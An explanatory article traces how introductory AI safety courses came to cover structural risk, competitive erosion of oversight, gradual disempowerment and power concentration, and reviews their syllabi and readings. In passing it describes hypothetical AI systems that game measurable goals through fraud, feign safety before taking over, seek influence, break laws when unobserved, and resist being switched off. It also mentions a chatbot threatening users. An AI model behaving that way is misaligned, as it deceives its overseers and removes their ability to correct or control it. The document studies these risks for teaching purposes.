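# How introductory AI safety courses came to teach structural risk, gradual disempowerment and power concentration

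## What are these risks, and how do introductory AI safety courses work?

Introductory AI safety courses are short programmes, most of them free, that teach newcomers how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and what people might do to prevent it. Non-profits run the best-known ones online, and student groups run smaller versions on campus. Much of the teaching consists of threat models, which are accounts of who or what could cause a catastrophe, and by which steps.

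For years the courses centred on one threat model, AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems take control from humans against their will. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not want it to have. In 2024 and 2025, courses began to give more attention to catastrophes that could happen without misaligned AI.

### One misaligned system, or none

The best-known story of AI takeover is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in 2003. Engineers tell a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to make as many paperclips as it can. The system gets rid of humans because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain material it could use.

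*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that stories like this usually rely on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including a trivial one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. These stories require a system with the wrong goal and the ability to overcome everyone who opposes it, but they don't require malice.

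Suppose the managers of a freight company check every decision its AI system makes about routes, suppliers and hiring. A competitor drops these checks and becomes quicker and cheaper, so the first company must do the same or go under. Banks, newsrooms and ministries face the same choice. In every case, the AI does what its owner asked. Eventually hardly anyone earns a wage, and governments live on taxes from AI profits, so they have little reason to listen to voters. Humans lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

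The reasoning behind the freight story comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI could push humans out of influence without any coordinated grab for power by machines. The main remedy for the paperclip maximiser is to build systems whose goals match their makers' goals. The systems in the freight story already meet that standard, and the paper concludes that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

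### Accidents, misuse and structure

The freight company's predicament is an example of structural risk, which arises from incentives and institutions shaped by AI rather than from one malfunctioning system or one malicious user. The idea goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article for the legal and security site Lawfare. At the time, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political disruption. An accident meant a system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain and leave out whatever made that step likely.

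Their best example is Uber's fatal self-driving crash of early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but so might a company and a market that did not reward switching off the brake.

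In that example, existing incentives made an AI system more dangerous. Conversely, AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system failing or taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the role of railways before the First World War. The trains worked as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation. According to one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped to spread the war.

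A rough test of whether a risk is structural, rather than a matter of misuse or an accident, is whether it would fall much if one person, such as the malicious user or the careless engineer, behaved differently. If it would stay about the same because somebody else would face the same pressures and do the same thing, the cause is structural.

On this division, AI takeover looks most like an accident, since engineers build a system that does something they did not intend. But a takeover could also have a structural cause. For example, a company might release a misaligned system early because a rival was about to release one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents, and their Uber case is an accident examined for its structural causes. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, notes that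 structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and that reserving the term for cases where structural causes matter most leaves a category with vague boundaries. So whether a course "covers structural risk" depends partly on how broadly one defines the term.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh instead distinguishes existential risks by how the catastrophe unfolds over time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, as in the paperclip story. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

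She illustrates the accumulative path with an imagined world of 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators and use the devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they make one another worse. For example, people who no longer agree on the facts find it harder to agree on a response to unemployment. Then a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

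Research on AI's social harms already covers the elements of the 2040 story, but Kasirzadeh says the field usually keeps that research apart from existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, goes further and reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, which excludes a combination of events that are bad in sum. Under his definition, the 2040 story is not a catastrophe. That seems a poor reason to leave it off a syllabus, but it helps explain why people came to treat takeover as the whole subject.

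Accumulative risk is close to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. But Kasirzadeh's path ends in a collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues allow for a world that never collapses. In that world, output grows quickly and people may even live comfortably while they lose any say over where resources go, so somebody watching for a collapse would miss the disempowerment.

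### Who intends it, and how fast does it come?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. In "sudden loss of control", the paper's term for AI takeover, a single AI agent competently carries out a plan, and the path to harm is fairly direct. In "gradual loss of control", nobody intends the result, many agents contribute to it, and feedback loops cause much of the harm. Whether anyone intends the outcome and whether it is sudden or slow are mostly enough to sort the risks that introductory courses teach.

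Power concentration means that a small group gains lasting and largely unchecked control over a country or the world with the help of AI. One route to it is an AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group relies on AI to seize state power illegitimately. Competitive erosion of oversight means that human checks on AI weaken because those who keep the checks fall behind those who drop them, as happened with the freight company.

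| Threat model | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Sudden or slow? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | No human does; the AI system may | Usually sudden |
| AI-enabled coup | Yes, a person or small group | A sudden seizure, perhaps after long preparation |
| Power concentration by other routes | Not necessarily; some people may only want to get richer | Mostly slow |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Slow |
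| Competitive erosion of oversight | No; each actor wants to keep up | Usually slow, possibly fast in a war |

An AI-enabled coup is misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, not an agentless catastrophe, because humans are responsible for it. No AI has to be misaligned, and the danger may come from an AI that obeys those humans perfectly. A coup unfolds much more like an AI takeover than like gradual disempowerment. Chin's historical precedent for sudden loss of control to an AI is itself a coup, the Chilean army's overthrow of Salvador Allende in 1973. The army coordinated covertly, seized power quickly, and began a 17-year dictatorship that proved very hard to reverse.

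Power concentration and gradual disempowerment also differ in who ends up in charge. In power concentration, a few people hold power over the rest. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that much of that power could pass to AI systems at the expense of humans generally, perhaps including those who expected to profit.

Competitive erosion of oversight differs from the other risks in the table because it describes a cause more than an outcome. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. Such pressure could help put AI in control of the economy, as in gradual disempowerment, or it could remove the human reviewer who would have caught a misaligned system before it took over. A lesson on competition may therefore be about AI takeover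 or one of the alternatives, and only the surrounding material shows which.

### How a cohort course works

Most of the courses that teach these ideas are cohort courses, in which small groups study the same material and meet regularly with a facilitator. The organisers divide the subject into units, usually one a week. Before each meeting, all participants complete the assigned core readings and often some short written exercises. Further readings are optional. The group then discusses the material, and the facilitator answers questions and keeps the conversation moving.

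One example is *AGI Strategy*, the entry course of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit with most of its staff in San Francisco and London. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The course takes 25 hours, spread over five weeks or compressed into five days. In each of its five units, participants read and write for three hours to prepare for a two-hour video call with about eight peers.

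Syllabus time is the number of minutes a course assigns to a topic in readings, exercises and live discussion, and it can be measured as a share of those hours. In a 25-hour course, a full unit takes up a fifth of the total and a half-hour core reading takes up 2%. An optional reading may reach only a few participants. When organisers say they have "added" a topic, they could mean a unit, a core reading or an optional reading.

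Older courses were longer. In 2024, BlueDot ran AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* for people interested in technical research. The course page lists eight weeks of study at four to five hours a week, followed by four weeks on a project of the participant's choice. Payment was optional, and each place cost BlueDot about £600, much of it presumably for running small groups.

The same page also invited friends, workplace groups and student societies to run their own versions with BlueDot's free public curriculum and session plans, provided they followed its guidance. A volunteer at a university could therefore start a course without designing one. This presumably spread BlueDot's choice of threat models to campuses where it didn't teach, though local organisers could keep the previous year's list or swap readings.

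### Who runs the courses, and for how many people

BlueDot grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its main course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals and later AI Safety Fundamentals. According to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the organisation spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism, and its founders had run earlier rounds of the course. Cambridge Effective Altruism is a local branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

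BlueDot Impact's *About us* page lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. By these figures, over half of the people BlueDot has taught came after the end of 2024, so the recent syllabi matter more than a list of versions would suggest. The figures are BlueDot's own and somewhat loose. Its entry course page gives both 12,000 people trained and "10,000+ alumni", and the totals include biosecurity courses. We can't tell from them how many people took any one syllabus.

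The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, runs a course built around a textbook by the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks. The 2024 round of its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* had nine weeks of taught content and four of project work, at about five hours a week. The format was close to BlueDot's, but the Center advertised a wider scope that included malicious use, accidents and "enfeeblement" as well as loss of control, and it stressed organisational and structural sources of risk. It held spring and summer cohorts in 2025. Edson's *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* advertised the round that ran from November 2025 to February 2026 to political scientists. People can also take a free abridged version on the teaching platform Coursera without joining a cohort.

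Smaller programmes add to the total. The organisers of the nine-week *Better Futures Fellowship*, which combines a discussion course and a project, report 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of various AI safety courses.

University groups usually ask for less time. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, the introductory programme of a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran for eight weeks in spring 2026. Teaching assistants led small weekly sections, and members had no work to do between meetings. BlueDot's course used to have the same name. MAIA opened another round in September 2026, and its sister group at Harvard runs a similar eight-week reading group on AI policy that includes dinner.

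Nobody seems to keep a full count of such groups. Kairos, an organisation that supports them, says its first mentoring programme helped organisers at more than 35 universities. In 2025 Kairos took over funding student organisers from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and combined the funding with mentoring in a single fellowship. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) call the groups one of the most common routes into the field and say that dozens of top universities still lack one.

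Credit courses, which count towards a degree, require more of students than BlueDot's entry course, which requires no particular background. Barak's *CS 2881R*, a graduate class on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025, met for nearly three hours every Thursday and required knowledge of basic machine learning and proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory.

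## What did courses teach about competition and lost oversight before 2025?

Well before 2025, courses taught that AI could cause a catastrophe without scheming, mostly through the argument that competition could erode oversight. But apart from one textbook course, they usually covered this in a single blog post or a few paragraphs of a broader reading. Later courses kept much of the argument, so this section explains it before covering which courses assigned which readings.

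### From the first delegated task to the point of no return

The argument starts with a company giving a task to an AI system because it does the task faster or more cheaply than a person. In BlueDot Impact's *What risks does AI pose?*, which Adam Jones wrote in 2024, AI systems begin with single tasks, move on to whole jobs, and may eventually run companies and government institutions. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because at each stage there is money to be made by delegating a little more.

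The company then has to give the system a goal, and measurable goals are much easier to set. Jones imagines an AI that runs a company with the goal of raising its share price. This may work for a while, but defrauding customers and falsifying the accounts also raise the share price, as long as regulators don't find out. The owners really want something like useful, lawful products. Jones suspects that a clever enough system could game that goal too.

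A human reviewer might catch the fraud, but reviewers are slow and expensive, and they understand less of what they approve as the system's strategies become more complex. War makes this worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how AI speeds up the fighting until human commanders can't keep up, which gives each side a reason to hand over more decisions to AI.

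As in the earlier freight story, a company that reduces its checks can then undercut one that keeps them, and the careful company has to do the same even if its managers would rather not.

By the time people want their oversight back, restoring it is too expensive, because the staff who knew the job have left and other companies' systems depend on the automated one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more political reason in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He argued that once AI systems do most of the work, almost all the actors are AI systems that don't want the change reversed, and together they are strong enough to prevent it.

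Few people would dispute that companies delegate or that checking costs money. Other steps in the argument are less obvious. Dropping the checks may not leave people worse off, since an AI that makes good decisions doesn't need much checking. A law that applies to every competitor might also stop the loss of oversight.

### Two freight firms

In an example with invented figures, two freight firms, Ashdown and Birch, each earn £500,000 a month, and each has an AI system that makes 10,000 decisions a month about routes and suppliers. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each decision and costs £24 an hour, so reviewing everything costs £40,000 a month. Without review, one decision in a hundred is a mistake that a reviewer would have caught. Each mistake costs the firm £250 and other people, such as drivers and small suppliers, another £350.

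Ashdown keeps its reviewers and Birch drops them.

| Monthly cost (invented) | Ashdown | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except review and mistakes | £460,000 | £460,000 |
| Human review | £40,000 | £0 |
| Mistakes, paid for by the firm | £0 | £25,000 |
| Total for the firm | £500,000 | £485,000 |
| Mistakes, paid for by other people | £0 | £35,000 |
| Total for everyone | £500,000 | £520,000 |

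Birch can now cut its prices by 3% and still break even. If Ashdown matches the new prices, it loses £15,000 a month, and if it doesn't, its customers leave. So Ashdown drops its reviewers too, although review was worth more to society than it cost.

This result depends on who pays for the mistakes. If Birch had to compensate everyone it harmed, the mistakes would cost it £60,000 a month, and keeping the reviewers would be cheaper. A rule requiring both firms to review their decisions would also keep the reviewers in place, because neither firm could then undercut the other by dropping them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation for this reason. But if only one decision in a thousand went wrong, the total harm would be £6,000 and the reviewers would be a waste of money. The argument therefore holds only if the total harm is large and falls on people outside the firm or on things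 the firm doesn't measure.

The change is also hard to reverse. With no reviewers to wait for, Birch can let its AI re-plan routes all day. Suppose that after two years the AI makes 100,000 decisions a month. Reviewing them all would take more than a hundred full-time staff and cost £400,000 a month, out of an income of £485,000. A rule requiring full review would have been a nuisance at the start, but it would now close the firm. Birch could review a sample instead, which a sensible regulator would probably ask for, but a sample would miss most of the individual mistakes.

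### Christiano on getting what you can measure

Jones took his version of the argument from *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a blog post that became a standard course reading. Christiano told two stories of catastrophe, with endings he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". He thought catastrophe would probably not look like a powerful, malicious system catching its creators by surprise.

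The whimper comes from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. I can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because I have no quick test of success. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it makes persuading Bob much easier but helps his judgement much less. Christiano sees the same gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between getting richer on paper and having more control over resources.

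Across a whole society the gap becomes dangerous. The police lower the number of complaints by suppressing them. Investors own shares in hugely profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has changed something. People notice and fix such problems for a while, but eventually the fixing becomes too complicated for humans, so they automate it, again with a goal they can measure. A country that tries to slow down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because for a while people really are getting richer.

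In the post, the bang comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training selects systems that perform well, and performing well helps these systems gain influence until they no longer need to. At first they make themselves useful and do no harm. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures in automated systems when humans depend on them too much to recover. This is AI takeover by many systems rather than one, so a course that assigns the post teaches takeover as well as the slow loss of control.

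Even the whimper story depends on misalignment. Christiano presented both stories as what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. In the comments, he described the whimper as much less gentle than many readers had found it. When a commenter complained that a Vox write-up had left out any military takeover by AI, Christiano replied that he did expect one, perhaps within about a year of the period described in the first story. He had concentrated on the earlier period because people could still do something then, and he considered the story's closing sentence, about humanity spreading through the stars, the most misleading. His median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid all of this.

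Another commenter worried that a vivid story about one risk would leave readers thinking that risk was the main or only one to worry about, which is a reasonable worry about a syllabus too.

### Critch on changing the actors

Christiano still focuses mainly on systems with bad goals, while *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) focuses mainly on competition. "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors rather than one.

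In his main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms start to trade mainly with one another and form what Critch calls a "production web", which needs nothing from companies outside it. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. The firms also sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against them because cases under competition law depend on whether consumers are better off. By the time people are sure that the firms aren't acting in humanity's interest, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out, and humans die.

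Critch then retells the story with different actors and the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In another, the banks automate themselves rather than lose the business. Some countries relax their regulations to attract these new firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out regardless of who carries out each step.

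His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, and it doesn't matter who. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company may not stop the production web, and could even be harder than changing the rules under which they all compete.

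This is much closer to structural risk than Christiano's post is. Critch cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe, though he says they pay little attention to the feedback loops that keep such processes going. He considers his approach and alignment work as compatible as chemistry and biology, and probably both necessary: AI systems should have strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and somebody should reduce the pressure to compete.

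It isn't obvious, however, that competition alone explains the outcome in Critch's story. A firm whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders can automate just as fully and trade just as fast as any other firm, but it would seem to have no reason to use up the oxygen they breathe. Critch avoids the problem by stipulating that the firms' real objectives are opaque and that training tuned them for productivity rather than human welfare. So the production web also involves misalignment, and competition explains why people deploy the misaligned systems and can't withdraw them. Shareholders of a single firm might be unable to save the oxygen alone, just as one country can't stop climate change, but the firms' owners, with obedient AI advisers, would have good reason to negotiate a limit. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues tried to make the case without assuming that individual systems are misaligned.

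### Hendrycks and the AI race

Hendrycks and colleagues made competition easier to teach by listing it as a separate risk. They divide catastrophic AI risks by cause into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They describe the cause of the AI race as "environmental/structural". This category covers pressures that push people to deploy unsafe AI, or hand control to AI, even though nobody benefits in the end.

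Their evidence that competition erodes safety comes mostly from older industries. Ford was losing customers to foreign carmakers in the 1960s and planned the Pinto in only 25 months. Its petrol tank sat near the rear bumper and could explode in a collision. Boeing rushed to match a rival Airbus plane, with too little testing and pilot training for a new control system, and 346 people died in two crashes. These cases are good evidence that companies under pressure cut corners, but weaker evidence that those companies win, since a jury later found Ford liable and both disasters became famous partly because outsiders could investigate them. In the AI version of the argument, a company would have to gain so much from cutting corners that punishment came too late or didn't matter.

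The military version is easier to believe in this respect, because the losing side may have no "later". Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who think that building more autonomous weapons carries a 10% risk of losing control of superhuman AI, but refusing to build them carries a 99% risk of losing a war. Such leaders might accept the 10% risk, even though it is a risk of everyone's extinction. In an accompanying story, commanders have always promised to keep a human in the loop, but they phase humans out because they don't trust their enemies to keep theirs. One system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

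The economic version ends in what the three authors call enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much work that they stop learning how anything works and can no longer run their own civilisation. They stress that this would probably come from a slide into dependence rather than a violent coup by AIs. It could happen even if governments provided generously for everyone who lost a job.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that competition acts like natural selection on AI systems, because developers copy the ones that do well. An AI that will break the law when nobody is looking has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may do better. An AI that people find too charming to switch off may also do better. Their story of an autonomous economy has a structural cause, but it ends much like a takeover, with systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can deactivate.

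They judge a failure to coordinate and stop AI races to be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, though they don't derive this from any estimate.

### Would anyone hand over control to a system they don't understand?

The usual objection to all of these stories is that organisations wouldn't put a system they don't understand in charge of anything important, and that if they did, the people overseeing it would catch the problem.

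Jones replies with the example of the British Post Office. In the late 1990s it introduced an IT system whose bugs caused errors in branch accounts. Its managers insisted that the system was reliable despite mounting evidence, and over the following years the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the subpostmasters who ran its branches. The courts should have acted as the human check, but by Jones's figures, 236 innocent people went to prison and the prosecutions directly caused at least four suicides. In 2019 the Post Office was still fighting cases with a defence it knew was false.

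The Post Office case is a strong reply to the claim that people don't trust systems they don't understand. It involved an ordinary accounting program, far simpler than any modern AI. It is less useful for understanding competition, since the Post Office wasn't competing with anyone when it defended its software. The Post Office also eventually lost, because lawyers, judges and journalists who didn't depend on the system could still examine it. The worry about AI is that the people and institutions who examine it might come to rely on it too, and the Post Office case doesn't show what would happen then.

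Another of Jones's examples fits the competitive argument better. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot early, although OpenAI had warned that the chatbot could give inaccurate or unhinged answers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Microsoft's chief executive said at the launch in February 2023 that a race was starting that day. Weeks later the chatbot was threatening users. So a large company knowingly released a flawed system because of a race, though a search chatbot is hardly comparable to a system that runs a ministry.

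### What the early reading lists assigned

The table shows where courses put these texts in their unit or week on how AI could cause a catastrophe. It omits the Center for AI Safety's course because the center taught from its own textbook.

| Course | Christiano 2019 | Critch 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues 2023 | Jones 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, alignment, early 2022 | Core | Not core | Not yet written | Not yet written |
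| BlueDot governance, August 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not yet written |
| BlueDot alignment, after March 2024 | Optional | Absent | Absent | Core |
| BlueDot governance, October 2024 or later | Absent | Absent | Optional | Core |

Richard Ngo designed the alignment curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge course that BlueDot grew out of. The January to March 2022 round had a week on "Threat models and types of solutions", with Christiano's post as a 20-minute core reading. The curriculum introduced his two stories as examples of outer misalignment, where developers reward the wrong thing, and inner misalignment, where a system learns a different goal from the one they rewarded. So participants met the whimper story mainly as a problem of badly specified goals. The post also described competition, but the curriculum didn't emphasize it. The other core readings that week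 covered a sudden acceleration in AI progress, AI systems that deceive their trainers, and the types of alignment research.

Some participants may not have read Christiano's post. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* let people who already knew a reading replace it with one from the further readings. The organisers also planned a governance track in late 2021. Their first rough plan replaced only weeks 5 to 7 of the alignment course, so both groups would still have been assigned the post, but they published a separate governance curriculum at the end of November.

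Structural risk may have received more attention a few months earlier. The undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from the Cambridge syllabus, spreads threat models over two weeks. It requires Christiano's post in week 3, Critch's in week 4, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article in week 8. In one exercise, students consider what stops profit-seeking companies from behaving catastrophically, and which of those restraints would also work on AI systems that seek influence.

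The list can't be older than 31 March 2021, when Critch's post came out. It still requires an essay on goal-directed agents that Ngo had made optional by November, so it is probably based on a mid-2021 version. If the compilers copied all three texts from Cambridge, the organisers removed two from the core within months. But the compilers may have added Critch's text or Zwetsloot and Dafoe's themselves.

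### BlueDot in 2023 and 2024

BlueDot's archived course pages show the last edited version of each course, which may differ from what the first participants read. A participant in the August 2023 governance course independently published its reading list as *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023). That list has the same five readings as the archived unit, BlueDot Impact's *Introduction to potential catastrophic risks from AI*, so the archived page is probably a good guide to the course.

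The unit began with BlueDot's own overview of how AI might worsen long-running catastrophic risks. It continued with a news article about AI agents speeding up the race between companies, an argument for technical alignment work, examples of AI systems gaming their goals, and a study of what researchers think about AI. The following week mostly covered misalignment and the difficulty of measuring safety. Week 5 returned to competition with Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield*, alongside readings on computer chips and non-proliferation. That placement suggests that BlueDot treated racing more as a problem for policy to manage than as a way humans could lose control without an AI takeover.

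In 2024 Jones's text became a core reading in both courses. The archived alignment unit, BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, lists it as core and moves Christiano's post to the optional readings. The March 2024 session plan gives this unit a different title, so the archived version must be later, and it doesn't prove that participants in March read Jones in the same week. In the governance course, BlueDot Impact's *The Promise and Perils of AI* also lists Jones as core, with Hendrycks and colleagues among two dozen optional readings. This unit includes Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, so its final version dates from that month or later.

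Participants used to read Christiano's original text, but now mostly read Jones's account of it. Jones leaves out the examples of Bob and Alice, the deceived investors, and the automated police, but explains more clearly why people would cut oversight and uses the Post Office to answer the obvious objection.

### What Jones separated

Jones sorts the risks of AI under fourteen headings, from malfunctions and copyright to war, and three of them concern loss of control. In gradual loss of control, people hand over power in the steps described earlier, until too much is going wrong and the systems are too complex or powerful to fix. In sudden loss of control, an AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can react in time. In active takeover, an AI tries to disempower humans, perhaps after pretending to be safe. Jones points out that the first two could happen without any AI intending it.

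This improved on the 2022 curriculum, which had placed the story of a slow catastrophe under outer misalignment. Jones still calls easily measured goals a form of outer misalignment, but he gives as much weight to costly oversight and to racing. A newcomer who read only these paragraphs would learn that a catastrophe can happen without anyone planning it.

Jones covers concentrated power under its own heading, "Authoritarianism, Inequality, and Bad Value Lock-in". Following the political scientist Allan Dafoe, Jones describes a world market in which the leading AI company can offer nearly every customer the best deal. The resulting wealth would make a coup more tempting, and AI could help suppress any revolution against it. With AI, a government could censor, watch and police its people without enlisting millions of willing officials. Some dictatorships have fallen when the dictator died,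 but an AI could keep one going for much longer.

Jones also discusses mass unemployment under this heading, not under gradual loss of control. He says there may be few jobs left for humans, but doesn't ask whether governments would still listen to people whose labour they no longer needed. His text therefore contains most of the ideas in the later lessons on gradual disempowerment and power concentration, but it covers each in a few paragraphs and doesn't connect them.

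### A discussion about brittle software and a vote on control

The live sessions were planned to give the topic more time. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024), for the alignment course that began in March, sets aside half an hour of session 1 for an activity called "Automation, software, and complex failures". Before the session, participants were to consider how AI would affect their own jobs and research a case of complex software failing. In the activity, they were to imagine similar failures in a world where AI systems have taken most of the jobs, or where governments rely on them for most decisions. The plan allots five minutes for writing, nine for comparing notes in pairs, and twelve for group discussion.

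This is a good exercise on dependence because a brittle automated government is easier to imagine after studying a real failure. But the prompt presupposes the dependence and leaves out why anyone would rely on fragile systems, which competition is supposed to explain. In the 45-minute role-play that followed, a secretive company is about to release an AI that can do many remote jobs. North Korea then steals the model and threatens to use it, so the later part of the role-play is about misuse.

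In the second session, participants voted by gut feeling on six claims, including "We won't hand over control to systems we don't understand". Two of the others were that AIs would compete with humans for resources and that good AIs would protect people from bad ones. Participants then discussed in pairs why they had voted differently. They had about half an hour for all six claims, so a group that agreed about handing over control may not have discussed it. Participants spent the rest of the session classifying case studies of misaligned systems as outer or inner misalignment.

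BlueDot could have expanded the subject when it added a session to the alignment course in June 2024, but it used the session for robustness, unlearning and control (BlueDot Impact, 2024). These are technical methods for making AI systems harder to misuse or keeping them in check. Its other main changes were to the introductory week and the projects, and it left the rest largely alone because participants had liked the March round so much.

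### A course with competition built in

The Center for AI Safety included competition in its course plan. The first chapter of its textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, uses the 2023 paper's categories, so "AI Race" has its own section alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs. According to the Center's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a later chapter uses game theory and bargaining theory to explain competitive pressures in AI development and why they make governance difficult.

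The course that ran from July to October 2024 had eight content sessions, and the book has eight chapters, so participants probably spent about a week on collective action problems. The Center for AI Safety considered an advanced track that would skip the first two weeks, including the overview of catastrophic risks. Participants on that track would still have reached the chapter on competition and been able to analyse Ashdown and Birch properly, including when two rivals can agree to keep their reviewers.

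At least one student group, AISIG in Groningen, switched to the Center's course partly because it covered more than misalignment. The group had taught AI Safety Fundamentals to more than 40 students over two years. AISIG's *Courses* announced the switch for 2024–25.

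## How does the gradual disempowerment argument work?

Competition can explain why firms and armies stop checking their AI systems, but not why people in general would end up worse off if those systems do what their owners want. To explain this, Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that economies, cultures and states treat people tolerably well largely because they can't run without them, and that AI could remove this dependence.

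Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems. An institution is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions that rely on human labour and thought also have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably cooperative, even when nobody insists on it. Kulveit and colleagues consider this implicit pressure more important than the deliberate acts, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Even history's worst regimes needed farmers, clerks and guards, which limited how long they could neglect basic needs.

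### The economy

Pay for human labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Most people can buy a cup of coffee because somebody pays them to work. The farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it also work for pay, so people can get coffee without anyone in the system having to care about them.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to the tasks that were left. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to do both. Firms would have reasons to switch besides the competitive ones already described. They can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for their human staff, and few similar taxes or rules apply to AI. And if students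 and companies expect AI to take a job, they may stop training people for it, which would make human workers less competitive before the AI is ready.

The paper includes a simple model, inspired by 2024 simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only humans can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last task is automated. They presumably rise because the remaining human tasks are a bottleneck, which makes the people who can do them very valuable. The model is an illustration rather than a forecast, but if it is roughly right, workers would be getting richer for much of the time when they could still do something about the collapse.

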